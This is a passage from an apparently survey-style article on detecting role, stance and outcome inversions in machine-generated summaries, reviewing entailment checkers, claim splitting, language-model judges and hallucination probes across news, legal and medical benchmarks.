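Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested checkers that run on an ordinary laptop. They used HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote plausible false answers, replies and summaries. Their measure, the *AUC*, is the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen false text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The entailment model scored 0.795 on answers to questions and 0.713 on dialogue, but only 0.567 on summaries. The other checkers also did little or no better than guessing on summaries.

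Many of the false summaries that went undetected differed from a faithful one by a single altered fact. Much of the problem was truncated input rather than difficulty noticing small errors. The entailment model received only the first 800 characters of each article, and the typical article had 3,458. If the relevant fact came later, the model had nothing to compare the summary with.

| What the entailment model received | AUC on summaries |
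|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Whole article in chunks, lowest-scoring summary sentence | 0.633 |
| Whole article in chunks, average over summary sentences | 0.683 |

The last two rows cover at most ten chunks of 800 characters and six summary sentences. The score fell at 3,200 characters because the input exceeded the model's configured length. No error message appeared, so a user would not have known. Splitting the input into chunks solved this but required about 20 times as many comparisons.

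Even at its best AUC, 0.683, the checker ranked a false summary above a faithful one about a third of the time. The errors in the summaries were also artificial, and Faujdar and Kadvani give no margins of error for these improvements. Still, before attributing a missed inversion to how the model handles grammar, one should check that the input included the sentence that was inverted.

### Splitting statements into claims

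Some checkers also split the generated sentences. HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, presented in August 2026, works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the claims in the generated text, up to ten of them, copying the wording.
2. A program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages of different lengths.
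3. An entailment model compares every claim with every passage. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, and the two can come from different passages.
4. The program combines the scores by multiplying them and taking the *n*th root for *n* claims. If any claim scores zero or less, it flags the whole text.

Their worked example contains a stance inversion. In the source, Mayor Ortiz says that a rail extension would shorten commutes, and council member Hsu votes against it. The summary says "Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion." The sentence about Hsu weakly supports this claim (0.18), the sentence about Ortiz contradicts it (0.86), and the score is −0.68. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Here, splitting has the advantage of giving the inversion its own score and showing the reviewer which source sentence it conflicts with.

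On QAGS-C, the set of news summaries whose labels Atasoy and colleagues later reviewed, the results were:

| Checker | Recall | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Same entailment model, whole article and whole summary | 52% | 83% |
| HallDetect, with three different language models | 96–100% | 58–64% |

High recall alone doesn't show that a checker works, because one that flagged every summary would have a recall of 100%. About 52% of these summaries are faulty by the original labels. If that share holds for the test, HallDetect wrongly flagged between 58% and 78% of the faithful summaries, while the plain model wrongly flagged only 11%. Balanced accuracy would then be 61% to 69% for HallDetect and 70% for the plain model, so splitting made the checker flag many more summaries without making it better at telling good ones from bad. On summaries of dialogue, nearly four out of five flags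 were wrong.

Oukelmoun and colleagues intended this, because they consider a missed error worse than a false alarm. They used a single cut-off, and another might give a better balance. Their comparison also changed how both the summary and the source were split, so it can't show which change raised the recall. They name a test against MiniCheck as the most important next experiment.

HallDetect could penalise accurate reports of a dispute, because it looks for the strongest contradiction anywhere in the source, and the source also includes the other side. For example, the source supports "Reis told the court that the Board had ignored her warning", but the passage in which Hale disputes this might count as a contradiction.

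### What gets lost in the split

Smaller claims are easier to check, but some errors are in the words that connect them. Like QASemConsistency's questions, a claim can lose its attribution, which makes a strict checker reject a faithful report. Splitting can also hide errors. A language model could reasonably split these two false sentences as follows:

| False sentence | Claims after splitting | Problem |
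|---|---|---|
| Hale told the court that the Board had ignored a warning. | Hale spoke to the court. The Board ignored a warning. | A lenient checker passes both, and the claimant inversion disappears. |
| The judge rejected the Board's claim despite Reis's evidence. | The judge rejected the Board's claim. Reis gave evidence. | Both claims are true, but "despite" put Reis on the wrong side. |

The last sentence would be accurate if it named Hale instead of Reis, because Hale's evidence favoured the Board. Checking the two claims, however carefully, cannot reveal the error, because it is in a word that neither contains.

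HallDetect's instruction to copy the wording should protect some attributions, and it keeps the language model from silently correcting a mistake. But the model is also instructed not to rephrase, so a claim that begins with "he" may stay that way. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns separated from the names they refer to as the main bottleneck, because they lead to false contradictions.

A better split keeps the speaker, the verb of saying and the reported content in one claim, and does not separate clauses joined by words such as "despite", "unlike" or "but". As with QASemConsistency, the checker should also test the complete sentence. If the sentence fails but every part passes, or the reverse, a person should review it.

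### Recall on exchanged roles, and testing one's own model

HANS gives the clearest measurement of recall on role swaps. BERT trained on MNLI detected 0% of them, and with suitable extra training it detected 100%. Both figures come from short artificial sentences and a model from 2018. The published results for FactCC, SummaC, HallDetect, and the checkers by Faujdar and Kadvani do not separate role swaps from other errors, and LLM-AggreFact's labels don't allow that separation. Later entailment models were trained on larger and harder datasets than MNLI alone, so they may detect role swaps far better than the original BERT, but a good overall score is not evidence of that, because BERT also scored well overall while missing every role swap.

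Finding out takes an afternoon. The tester needs minimal pairs with controls, such as the four sentences in which the Board or Norvik sues in the active or the passive, and should run each set in three ways:

1. Compare each statement with the one source sentence that decides it.
2. Compare it with the full source.
3. Put it in a summary of normal length and run the complete checker, with any splitting and averaging.

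At each stage the tester should record the entailment probabilities as well as the verdicts. If the true versions score 0.45 and the false ones 0.10, the model can tell them apart and only the cut-off is wrong. If both score 0.95, no cut-off will help. The pattern of failures also suggests what to change:

| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts true and false versions alike | Word-overlap shortcut | A different model, or training on exchanged roles |
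| It rejects true passives and synonyms | It treats any change of wording as an error | More true rewordings in the training data |
| It succeeds with one sentence but fails with the full source | Input too long or cut short | Overlapping passages of a few sentences |
| It succeeds with the full source but fails in the complete checker | Lost pronouns or attributions, or an average that hides the error | Names in place of pronouns, and a separate score for each statement |

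The claimant pairs should have a third version with no speaker, such as "The Board had ignored a warning". If the model labels it as entailed, the model still has the "said that" problem from HANS, and the checker will miss cases where a summary presents a claim as fact.

Retraining a model on such pairs requires true and false examples of every construction. If every passive in the training data is false, the model can learn to reject all passives. The final test should include at least one construction that is absent from the training data, such as "Norvik faced a lawsuit from the Board".

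## Checking with a language model as judge

One can give a language model the Harbour Board source and ask whether it supports the sentence "Norvik faced a lawsuit from the Board". A model used as a judge in this way needs no parser or list of verbs, and it can handle long sources. Song, Su and colleagues noted in *FineSurE* (2024) that the GPT-4 models could already take in about 128,000 tokens at once, while the entailment model that Faujdar and Kadvani tested often received only the first 800 characters of an article. A judge can also give reasons, which a person can check against the source. How many inversions it catches depends heavily on its setup.

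### The whole text or one statement

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, tested two ways of using a language model as judge on summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. In one, the judge saw the transcript and the whole summary and answered yes or no. In the other, it saw the transcript and one sentence of the summary at a time, and the summary failed if any sentence failed. Each summary covered a set topic that was either central or marginal to the conversation. The table gives GPT-4's balanced accuracy.

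| Summaries | Whole summary at once | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, main topic | 58.2% | 63.7% |
| Interviews, marginal topic | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| Meetings, main topic | 56.6% | 74.7% |
| Meetings, marginal topic | 80.0% | 83.1% |

A summary sentence judged on its own may not show who "he" or "this witness" is. Tang and colleagues left out the preceding summary sentences because adding them made no difference to accuracy in an early trial. But that result is an average over all errors, and detecting a claimant inversion may require the missing name. *FineSurE* avoids this problem by putting the whole summary in the prompt, one sentence per line, and having the judge give a separate verdict on each line.

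### Quotes and reasons

Song and colleagues also varied what the judge had to write. They used Llama 3 70B on the news summaries in FRANK.

| The prompt asks for | Errors caught | Correct sentences passed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| An error class | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| A class and a reason | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| A class and a quote from the source | 88.7% | 94.7% |
| A class, a quote and a reason | 90.7% | 92.3% |

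The plain question did at least as well as anything more elaborate. Tang and colleagues likewise found that asking for an explanation did not improve the verdicts and made most of their judges less consistent from one run to the next. Telling a judge to explain before giving a verdict didn't help, because the explanation tended to open with the verdict and then give reasons.

Quotes still help the reviewer. A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the source, and the reviewer can then read one passage instead of the whole document. The reviewer has to read that passage because a judge can quote it accurately and still misreport who did what in it.

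### Filling in the source first

A judge that has already seen a false sentence may read the source in a way that fits it. The outline below is meant to prevent this by having the judge record the source's relations before it sees the output.

1. Give the judge only the source. For every event, decision and reported statement, ask it to fill in the actor, action, target, speaker and result, with a short quote as evidence. It should write "not stated" where the source is silent, and treat the source as correct even if it believes otherwise.
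2. Save those rows so that the judge can't revise them. Then show it the output and ask it to fill in the same five fields for each statement, using names in place of pronouns.
3. Ask it to pair the rows that describe the same event and list every field that differs.
4. Only then ask for a verdict on each statement.

Suppose the output reads "Tom Hale told the court that the Board had ignored a warning. The judge upheld the Board's claim." The paired rows would be:

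| Text | Actor | Action | Target | Speaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | the Board | ignored | Reis's warning | Ana Reis | not stated |
| Output | the Board | ignored | a warning | Tom Hale | not stated |
| Source | the judge | ruled on | the Board's claim | – | rejected |
| Output | the judge | ruled on | the Board's claim | – | upheld |

The claimant inversion shows up in the speaker column and the outcome inversion in the result column. If the source is too long to list everything, the first step can name the events of interest neutrally, as in "the lawsuit over the spill", which doesn't reveal who sued.

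The instruction to treat the source as correct addresses a problem that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents in judges that grade short answers. When the researchers replaced the reference answers with wrong ones, the judges' accuracy fell by as much as 48 percentage points, although some lost almost nothing. In one item, the reference and the candidate answer both named Bing Russell, instead of Shere Khan, as Mowgli's main enemy. The judge should have accepted the match, but it rejected the answer because it took the reference to be incorrect. A judge that overrides the reference in this way could pass an output that wrongly "corrects" a surprising claim in the source.

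The experiments by Tang, Song and their colleagues are not evidence for putting the source before the output, because their judges saw both texts together. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a related idea, having the judge record evidence before giving a verdict. Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries. Under the standard prompt, a model picked the better summary and explained its choice. Under the alternative, it first wrote notes with quotes, which it could not change afterwards, and then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

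Fixed notes made the verdicts much steadier. When the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, the models called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases with fixed notes, but almost never under the standard prompt. In another test, the researchers attached false labels saying what kind of system had written each summary, then revealed the true ones. The models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time under the standard prompt, and 5% to 22% with fixed notes.

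Steady verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, since a judge that always called a tie would look perfectly steady here. Tapwal and colleagues did not measure how many errors the judges caught, and the judges could see the summaries throughout, so the case for reading the source first rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A tester can check whether this step helps a particular judge by running the same minimal pairs with and without it.

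### One judge or several

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a language model inserted errors into correct mathematical reasoning, for example by flipping a comparison or swapping two quantities. All three judges caught the error in 79.8% of the altered steps, and at least one judge missed it in the rest.

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of verdicts. Suppose three judges each have 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, make mistakes independently, and check 10,000 statements, of which 100 are inverted.

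| Rule for flagging a statement | Inversions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80 | 495 |
| Any of the three flags it | 99 | 1,412 |
| At least two flag it | 90 | 72 |

The majority rule's excellent figures are a best case, because judges learn from similar data and probably make mistakes on the same sentences. If all three miss the same 20 inversions, no rule will recover them. A vote also counts a weak judge's verdict as much as a strong one's, and Kochelka and colleagues found that two judges could differ widely in how often they matched human scores.

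Running one judge several times is a poor substitute for using several different judges. In Tang and colleagues' test, GPT-4's verdicts were nearly identical across three runs (a kappa of 0.90 to 0.96), so a vote among them would mostly repeat its mistakes.

### What judges missed in dialogue summaries

*TofuEval* is now mainly of historical interest because its judges date from 2023, but it shows which errors they found hard to detect. Five language models wrote the dataset's 1,479 summaries of 100 transcripts. Professional linguistic annotators labelled each sentence and explained every error. The table shows how well GPT-4 and the entailment model AlignScore did on single sentences from the interview summaries.

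| | GPT-4: errors missed | GPT-4: false alarms | AlignScore: errors missed | AlignScore: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic | 69% | 1% | 38% | 24% |
| Marginal topic | 34% | 6% | 22% | 26% |

GPT-4 rarely flagged correct text, but it missed more than two thirds of the errors on the main topics. The researchers attribute this to the type of error. Models asked about a marginal topic often add material from outside the transcript, and every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which caught only about half of these additions, detected them fairly easily. Errors about a main topic more often rearrange what the transcript contains, as inversions do.

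The language models caught far fewer errors than the specialised checkers in all six other classes: wrong references, contradictions, opinions stated as fact, faulty reasoning, wrong tense or modality, and subtle shifts of meaning. Inversions are mostly wrong references or contradictions. One published contradiction is a stance inversion, in which a summary said that experts disagreed with airlines' claim that bad weather was beyond their control, though the experts had not disputed it.

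Newer judges have had trouble with similar errors. *DIAL-SUMMER* includes a "changed meaning" class for any altered word or phrase that changes what a speaker said. On whole summaries, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% on this class and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 52%, where guessing would give 50%. On "wrong linking", where a summary joins the wrong items from the conversation, they scored 69% and 54%. The researchers suspect that the models accept more rewording than the annotators did. Both classes also include many errors that aren't inversions, such as replacing mushrooms with tofu.

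Listing specific error types in the prompt, including swapped speakers, helped a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.5% on single sentences with the list, and 58.4% when the prompt asked only about contradictions and additions.

### Detecting an error and naming it

A judge may flag the right sentence but misidentify the error in it. *FineSurE* prompts the judge to give each sentence one of nine labels: "no error", one of the seven FRANK classes, or "other error". The table compares how well two models detected errors with how well they classified them.

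| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an error (balanced accuracy) | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Naming its class (average of seven) | 42.2% | 52.6% |
| Entity errors named correctly | 63.7% | 69.2% |
| Predicate errors | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Coreference errors | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| Discourse link errors | 19.4% | 42.3% |

Choosing among the seven classes at random would give 14.3%, so the models did learn something from the definitions. The labels also account for part of the gap. FRANK's own annotators agreed only moderately on the class of an error. *InFi-Check* adds that many FRANK items contain several kinds of error, but a model tends to report only the main one, so its score is too low.

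Even so, a reviewer shouldn't rely on the label. If the judge model flags "The judge upheld the Board's claim" as content from outside the source, the reviewer will assume the source has no such ruling, when it does contain the ruling, with the opposite outcome. The five fields in the outline above are more useful than a label because the reviewer can look up each one.

### Finding the faulty words

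In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can find the exact words that are wrong. They took well-rated answers from AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit, and had a language model insert an error into each. The model either negated a claim or replaced a term, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". People then discarded the changes that were implausible or not false, leaving 527 negations and 474 replacements.

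The judges received no source text, so they had to recognise the errors from their own knowledge of science. *ReFACT* therefore tests knowledge as well as careful reading, and the task should be easier for a judge that has the source. The negations in the set resemble outcome inversions, but the replacements are substitutions, so no item tests whether a judge can detect swapped roles.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
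|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether one answer contains an error | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Picks the false answer from a pair | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Locates a negation | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Locates a replaced term | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

All figures are accuracies, and guessing would give 0.50 in the first two rows. A location counted as correct if the words shared by the judge's answer and the true error made up at least half of all the words in either. The target was the whole sentence for a negation but only the term for a replacement, so target size may explain part of GPT-4o's gap between 0.66 and 0.47. Two smaller Gemma models located replaced terms slightly better than negations.

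Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 answers in which judges failed to locate the replaced term. In 90.6% of them, the words the judge chose did not overlap with the error, and 61% were unrelated to it in meaning, so imprecise boundaries don't explain most of the failures. The judges often picked a prominent technical term, a name or a general scientific phrase. Larger models did this only slightly less often. Adding examples with step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma 3 27B's score for detecting errors from 0.71 to 0.64. When the researchers marked the wrong term and asked for the right one, GPT-4o supplied it 28% of the time.

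Most models did worse when comparing two answers side by side than when judging one alone, even though seeing where the answers differ should make the task easier. GPT-4o's F1 on the false answers fell from 0.67 to 0.53, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Gemma 3 12B was an exception in accuracy, which rose from 0.65 to 0.71. For inversions, it is safer to compare each version with the source separately than to ask which of two versions is right.

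These figures are an outdated guide to current judges because the newest models tested came out in early 2025. Results from 2026 suggest that detecting an inserted error has become easier than locating it. In *C2-Faith*, the judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the kind of edit. But in *HalluPeer* (2026), which tests whether models can find false passages in scientific peer reviews, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.58 when partial overlap counted and 0.46 when the boundaries had to be exact. Models trained for the task did substantially better. Both tests differ from *ReFACT* in subject and scoring, so they don't show how much better a current model would do on *ReFACT*.

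### Why detectors of invented names find nothing to flag

Some detectors read a model's internal activity while it writes, which costs much less than running a separate judge. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained one to flag invented names, dates and citations. For each token *i* it computes

*pᵢ* = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

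where **h**ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token in one of the model's late layers, **w** and *b* are learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A name's score is the highest *pᵢ* among its tokens. The training labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, which looked up each name or date on the web and marked it as supported or not.

A stronger version of the detector, which also slightly adjusts the model itself, reached an AUC of 0.90 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty. It found about 70% of the invented items at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

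In "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board", though, both names are real. If the labels mark each name separately, both count as supported, and the training doesn't teach the detector to flag the sentence. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors assert a false relation between real entities, which leaves no single invented entity to detect. They add that the method does not target text that contradicts a given source, because the labels are based on comparing each item with the outside world.

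In practice the limit is a little less strict. When the labelling model couldn't attribute an error to one name, it sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as a claim that the Senate never ratified something because of a particular senator's opposition. The detector may therefore learn to flag some false relations. But half of the marked phrases were no more than five tokens long, so its training data included few such cases. Obeso and colleagues also mention earlier work that trained similar detectors to find conflicts with a source document. That work is a more promising starting point for detecting inversions.

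### Polished style and a judge's own outputs

An inversion can be as fluent as a correct statement, so a judge that rewards good prose can miss it. Tapwal and colleagues measured how much style alone can change a judge's verdicts. They took pairs of summaries with the same content and either padded one with redundant text or reworded it to sound more confident. The table shows the increase in the share of verdicts favoring the altered summary, as a range across the five models.

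| Prompt | Padded | More confident |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better summary | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Write and fix the evidence first | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

Asking the models to consider a list of criteria made them easier to sway. The researchers suspect that a confident tone raised the marks for criteria such as fluency, which a prompt for checking faithfulness doesn't need to mention. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and the results have no margins of error, so they don't show how strongly a current frontier model would react.

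The models were also choosing between two texts. A judge that is asked whether a source supports one statement may be less affected by assertive wording. This is easy to test with minimal pairs. The tester adds a more assertive version of each false sentence, such as "Norvik Shipping unquestionably sued the Harbour Board", and checks whether the judge passes it more often than the original.

A judge model's preference for its own outputs is harder to measure, because those outputs may really be better. Tapwal and colleagues' judges often preferred summaries written by language models to summaries made by copying sentences from the document, but the researchers attributed much of this to differences in quality. *FineSurE*, which uses GPT-4 Turbo by default, rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries as more faithful than GPT-4 Turbo's own. Without human ratings of the same summaries, neither result shows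 how large the bias is.

For inversions, a model's bias toward its own writing matters less than the chance that it repeats a mistake. A model that misread who sued whom when writing a summary may misread it again when judging. That would fit Tam and colleagues' finding that models were worst at spotting errors in their own summaries, although those models were much older and scored texts by probability. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different developer. *DIAL-SUMMER* kept its summarizer, Llama 3.3 70B, off the panel of judges, but one judge was the closely related Llama 3.1 70B, and the paper warns that its results could still show self-preference bias.

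## Checking stance and outcome

A checker that labels every participant correctly can still miss a reversed position, so it also has to compare whether someone is for or against a claim and which way a result went. "Hale agreed with what Reis said" and "Hale disputed what Reis said" differ only in the verb. Tracing pronouns and confirming the speaker won't catch the reversal, because the people are the same in both. Rejecting every change of verb would also reject faithful summaries, since a summary of the second sentence might correctly say that Hale "challenged" or "contradicted" Reis.

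### Words that carry direction

Negation and verbs such as "dispute" and "reject" reverse a statement, so two of them in one sentence tend to cancel out. "The judge refused to set aside an order rejecting the Board's claim" contains three reversals ("refused", "set aside" and "rejecting"), so the claim fails. A summary that drops "refused to" turns this into a success for the Board. Counting reversals is a useful first pass, but it treats "Hale did not dispute it" as agreement, when Hale may only have said nothing. A check therefore needs a value for people who take no position.

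Models seem to handle negations better than antonyms. On SummEdits, GPT-4 did better with inserted negations than with antonyms, and on ReFACT, GPT-4o located negations more easily than replaced terms.

Some verbs also imply which side the speaker is on. "Reis conceded that the Board had ignored her warning" has the right speaker and claim, but "conceded" suggests that the fact hurts her side, so a reader may think she is a witness for the Board.

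Hedges usually change the strength of a statement, not its direction. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, told models summarizing science papers to write "the authors suggest" rather than "the study proves". Losing such a hedge exaggerates a finding without reversing it. A few hedges do change the direction, though. If Hale had "little reason" to doubt Reis, he mostly believed her, whereas "a little reason" means he had some doubt.

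Changing either the comparative word or the order of the names can reverse the meaning of a comparison. If Norvik's repair cost less than the Board's, then "Norvik's repair cost more than the Board's" and "The Board's repair cost less than Norvik's" are both false. Making both changes gives a true sentence, "The Board's repair cost more than Norvik's". A role check may detect the swapped names but miss the change from "less" to "more".

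Stance is hardest to check when it depends on distant passages rather than a single word. If a writer describes a view and rejects it several paragraphs later, a checker that retrieves only the first passage will find good support for the wrong position.

### Comparing positions, then results

The procedure below treats positions and results separately, because a text can get one right and the other wrong.

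1. List each position in the source with its holder, its target and the position itself. The holder is whoever puts the view forward as their own. The target should be a full claim or proposal, such as "that the Board ignored the warning", because "the warning" is only a topic. The position is "accepts", "rejects", "mixed" or "none stated". Read on far enough to find any rebuttal.
2. Do the same for the generated text, replacing pronouns with names.
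3. Pair the rows that have the same holder and target. "Accepts" against "rejects" is a stance inversion.
4. List each result in both texts with what was decided or measured, the two sides or groups, and the direction. For medical results, a prompt in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) offers five useful values: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data and uncertain effect.
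5. Express both directions from the same side before comparing them, so that "the Board lost" and "Norvik won" count as a match.

Suppose a summary of the court case reads, "Tom Hale accepted that the Board had ignored a warning about a valve. The judge refused to dismiss the Board's claim but ordered the Board to pay Norvik's costs."

| Holder or decider | Target | Source | Summary | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
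| Reis | That the Board ignored her warning | accepts | – | omitted |
| Hale | That the Board ignored her warning | rejects | accepts | stance inversion |
| The judge | The Board's claim against Norvik | fails | survives | outcome inversion |
| The judge | Costs | the Board pays Norvik's | the Board pays Norvik's | match |

The last row shows why each result needs its own line. The summary states the costs correctly, so a checker that looked for any support for the ruling could find it in the costs.

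### A ranking reversed in an abstract

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues report a real example of a reversed result. They asked five models to each write an abstract from the text of the team's unpublished paper, and told them not to go beyond what the paper states. They then checked every claim and found eight errors, two of which they labelled "finding inversion".

One was in the abstract by GPT-5.4. In the paper, when people rated the summaries, GPT's came closest to those written by humans, but the abstract ranked Claude first and GPT second. The other was by Gemini 3.1 Pro and concerned model judges' bias towards their own output. According to the paper, this bias raised scores for coherence and conciseness, but Gemini wrote that it raised scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Both sentences use only names and terms from the paper.

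Two errors in five abstracts of a single paper can't establish a rate, but they show that the problem still occurs in models newer than the early summarizers. The same study shows why fluency is a poor guide to faithfulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, human readers rated summaries by people 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but they rated GPT's and Claude's summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence.

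### Arguments and holdings in legal research

A court's *holding* is its decision on a legal question. Its written opinion also describes the parties' arguments and lower courts' rulings, many of which the court rejects. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested how well commercial research tools distinguish holdings from this other material. In spring 2024, the researchers put 202 preregistered legal questions to three such tools and GPT-4, and graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grades 85.4% of the time.

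Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave misleading or false information in more than one in six answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in a third. These rates cover all kinds of error, and the study does not report reversed holdings separately. "Reasoning errors", the category that should contain most misread opinions, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's faulty answers and 28% of Lexis's. The tools have changed since the study, so its examples are now more useful than its rates. In four of the ten published Westlaw errors, the tool states the opposite of a holding, and in two more it confuses a party with the court.

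| Case | Westlaw's answer | What the opinion shows |
|---|---|---|
| *Doo v. Packwood* | The court found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable. | The trial court had found this, and the higher court reversed it. |
| *Chizmar v. Mackie* | Alaska's Supreme Court noted that public policy barred damages for emotional harm without physical injury. | The trial court had held this, and the Supreme Court reversed it. |
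| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognised users' rights in what they made in the game *Second Life*. | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant. |
| *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* | The court recognised a federal statute as unconstitutional. | The defendant argued this, and the court rejected it. |

In each case the tool attributed a view that appears in the opinion to the wrong court or party. For a stance check, the holder field should therefore say whether the speaker is the majority, a dissenting judge, a lower court or a party, since "the court" would not be precise enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an evaluation should examine the relation between each claim and the authority behind it, because a dissent can't support the same claim as a controlling statute.

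*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests how well current systems catch misrepresented holdings and other errors. The test was built from 1,000 excerpts of real appeal briefs, half of them with inserted errors, and 300 model-written statements of holdings. An *agent* (a model that can search legal databases and read opinions over many steps) checked a test portion of 390 items. With GPT-5, it found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings. But only 40.8% of its flags for errors of all kinds were right, so someone would have to reject about three false alarms for every two real errors. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was right in 76.1% of its flags, but it found 62.8% of all the errors, compared with 84.4% for the GPT-5 agent.

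These figures are only a rough guide to reversed holdings. The misrepresented holdings include other changes of meaning, such as an added restriction to Kansas law. The agents also had to find each opinion themselves, and some were missing from the free database, so checking should be easier when the source is already available.

A model checking a summary can miss a reversed outcome, as a Korean example in *TriBench-Ko* (2026) shows. The country's Supreme Court had rejected an appeal court's reasoning and sent a mortgage case back, but the model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court upheld that reasoning. The reversal was plausible because the summary used concepts that do come up in disputes over a person's capacity to sign a contract.

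### Which way a treatment worked

Recent models are very good at identifying the direction of a single, clearly stated trial result. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) edited the abstracts of 250 cancer trials to reverse whether each trial had met its main goal, changing as little else as possible. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 then classified each altered trial as positive or negative.

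The models followed the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases, even though they might have memorized the real result. Adding the original paper's identifier, which could have helped them recall it, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude and made almost no difference for GPT-5.2. Most of Claude's errors were on trials whose results the researchers had changed from negative to positive. It missed about 8% of these without the identifier and 10% with it.

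A model is therefore a reasonable choice for filling in the direction field, at least for trials like these, with two groups and one main goal. The models had to answer with one word, so the experiment did not test whether they would keep the direction right while writing a summary.

Combining several trials is harder. *MS2*, a 2021 study of systems that summarize medical reviews, had people label the direction of the treatment effect in generated and human-written summaries. The labels matched for only 67 of the 133 pairs. The other 66 were not all reversals, because the labels also included "no change" and "insufficient evidence". The systems are long out of date, but the design is still good because it compares directions and ignores wording.

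Automating that comparison requires a reliable way to extract the direction. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) used a ready-made classifier that correctly labeled 68.6% of human-written review summaries. The classifier predicts only whether a treatment had a significant effect, so it would give a significant benefit and a significant harm the same label. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) instead used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the direction from answers to patients' questions. The researchers tested three models on a related task with five possible directions, and accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 66.7%. They consider that task harder than extracting the direction from an answer, because it requires combining several abstracts.

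The direction of an outcome also means little without the comparison group. In an example from *FactPICO* (2024), a trial divided 80 patients equally between melatonin and a placebo. Llama 2's plain-language version said that the medicine "was given to 80 people". It left out the placebo group, so a reader can't tell what any improvement was compared with.

"Lower" can be good or bad, depending on what the trial measured. *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (2023) describes a summary that reported the effect on weight correctly but treated weight loss as undesirable. The record should therefore keep the measured change separate from whether it helped the patient:

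| Field | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | drug, compared with placebo | drug, compared with placebo |
| Measure | body weight | body weight |
| Direction | lower | lower |
| Benefit or harm | benefit | harm |

Whoever fills in these fields should take the direction from the result for the trial's main goal, not from the paper's conclusion. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) explains that reports of cancer trials can contain *spin*, wording that misleads readers about how well a treatment worked, and that spin is most common in the conclusions. A summary that accurately copies a spun conclusion could still misreport the trial.

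Larger evaluations rarely count reversed effects separately. For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) collected 1,800 summaries of 200 trials, written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for doctors, patients and insurers. One person scored 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the worst average, 1.55, while selective reporting averaged 2.71. A reversed effect could lower the score for factual accuracy, statistical integrity or unsupported claims, so none of the six averages shows how often effects were reversed.

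In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) warn that a reader might trust a generated result that is the opposite of the one in the source paper. They found incorrect information in 14 of 120 passages they generated with GPT-3 in 2022, but don't say how many of these were reversals.

### The balance of a whole debate

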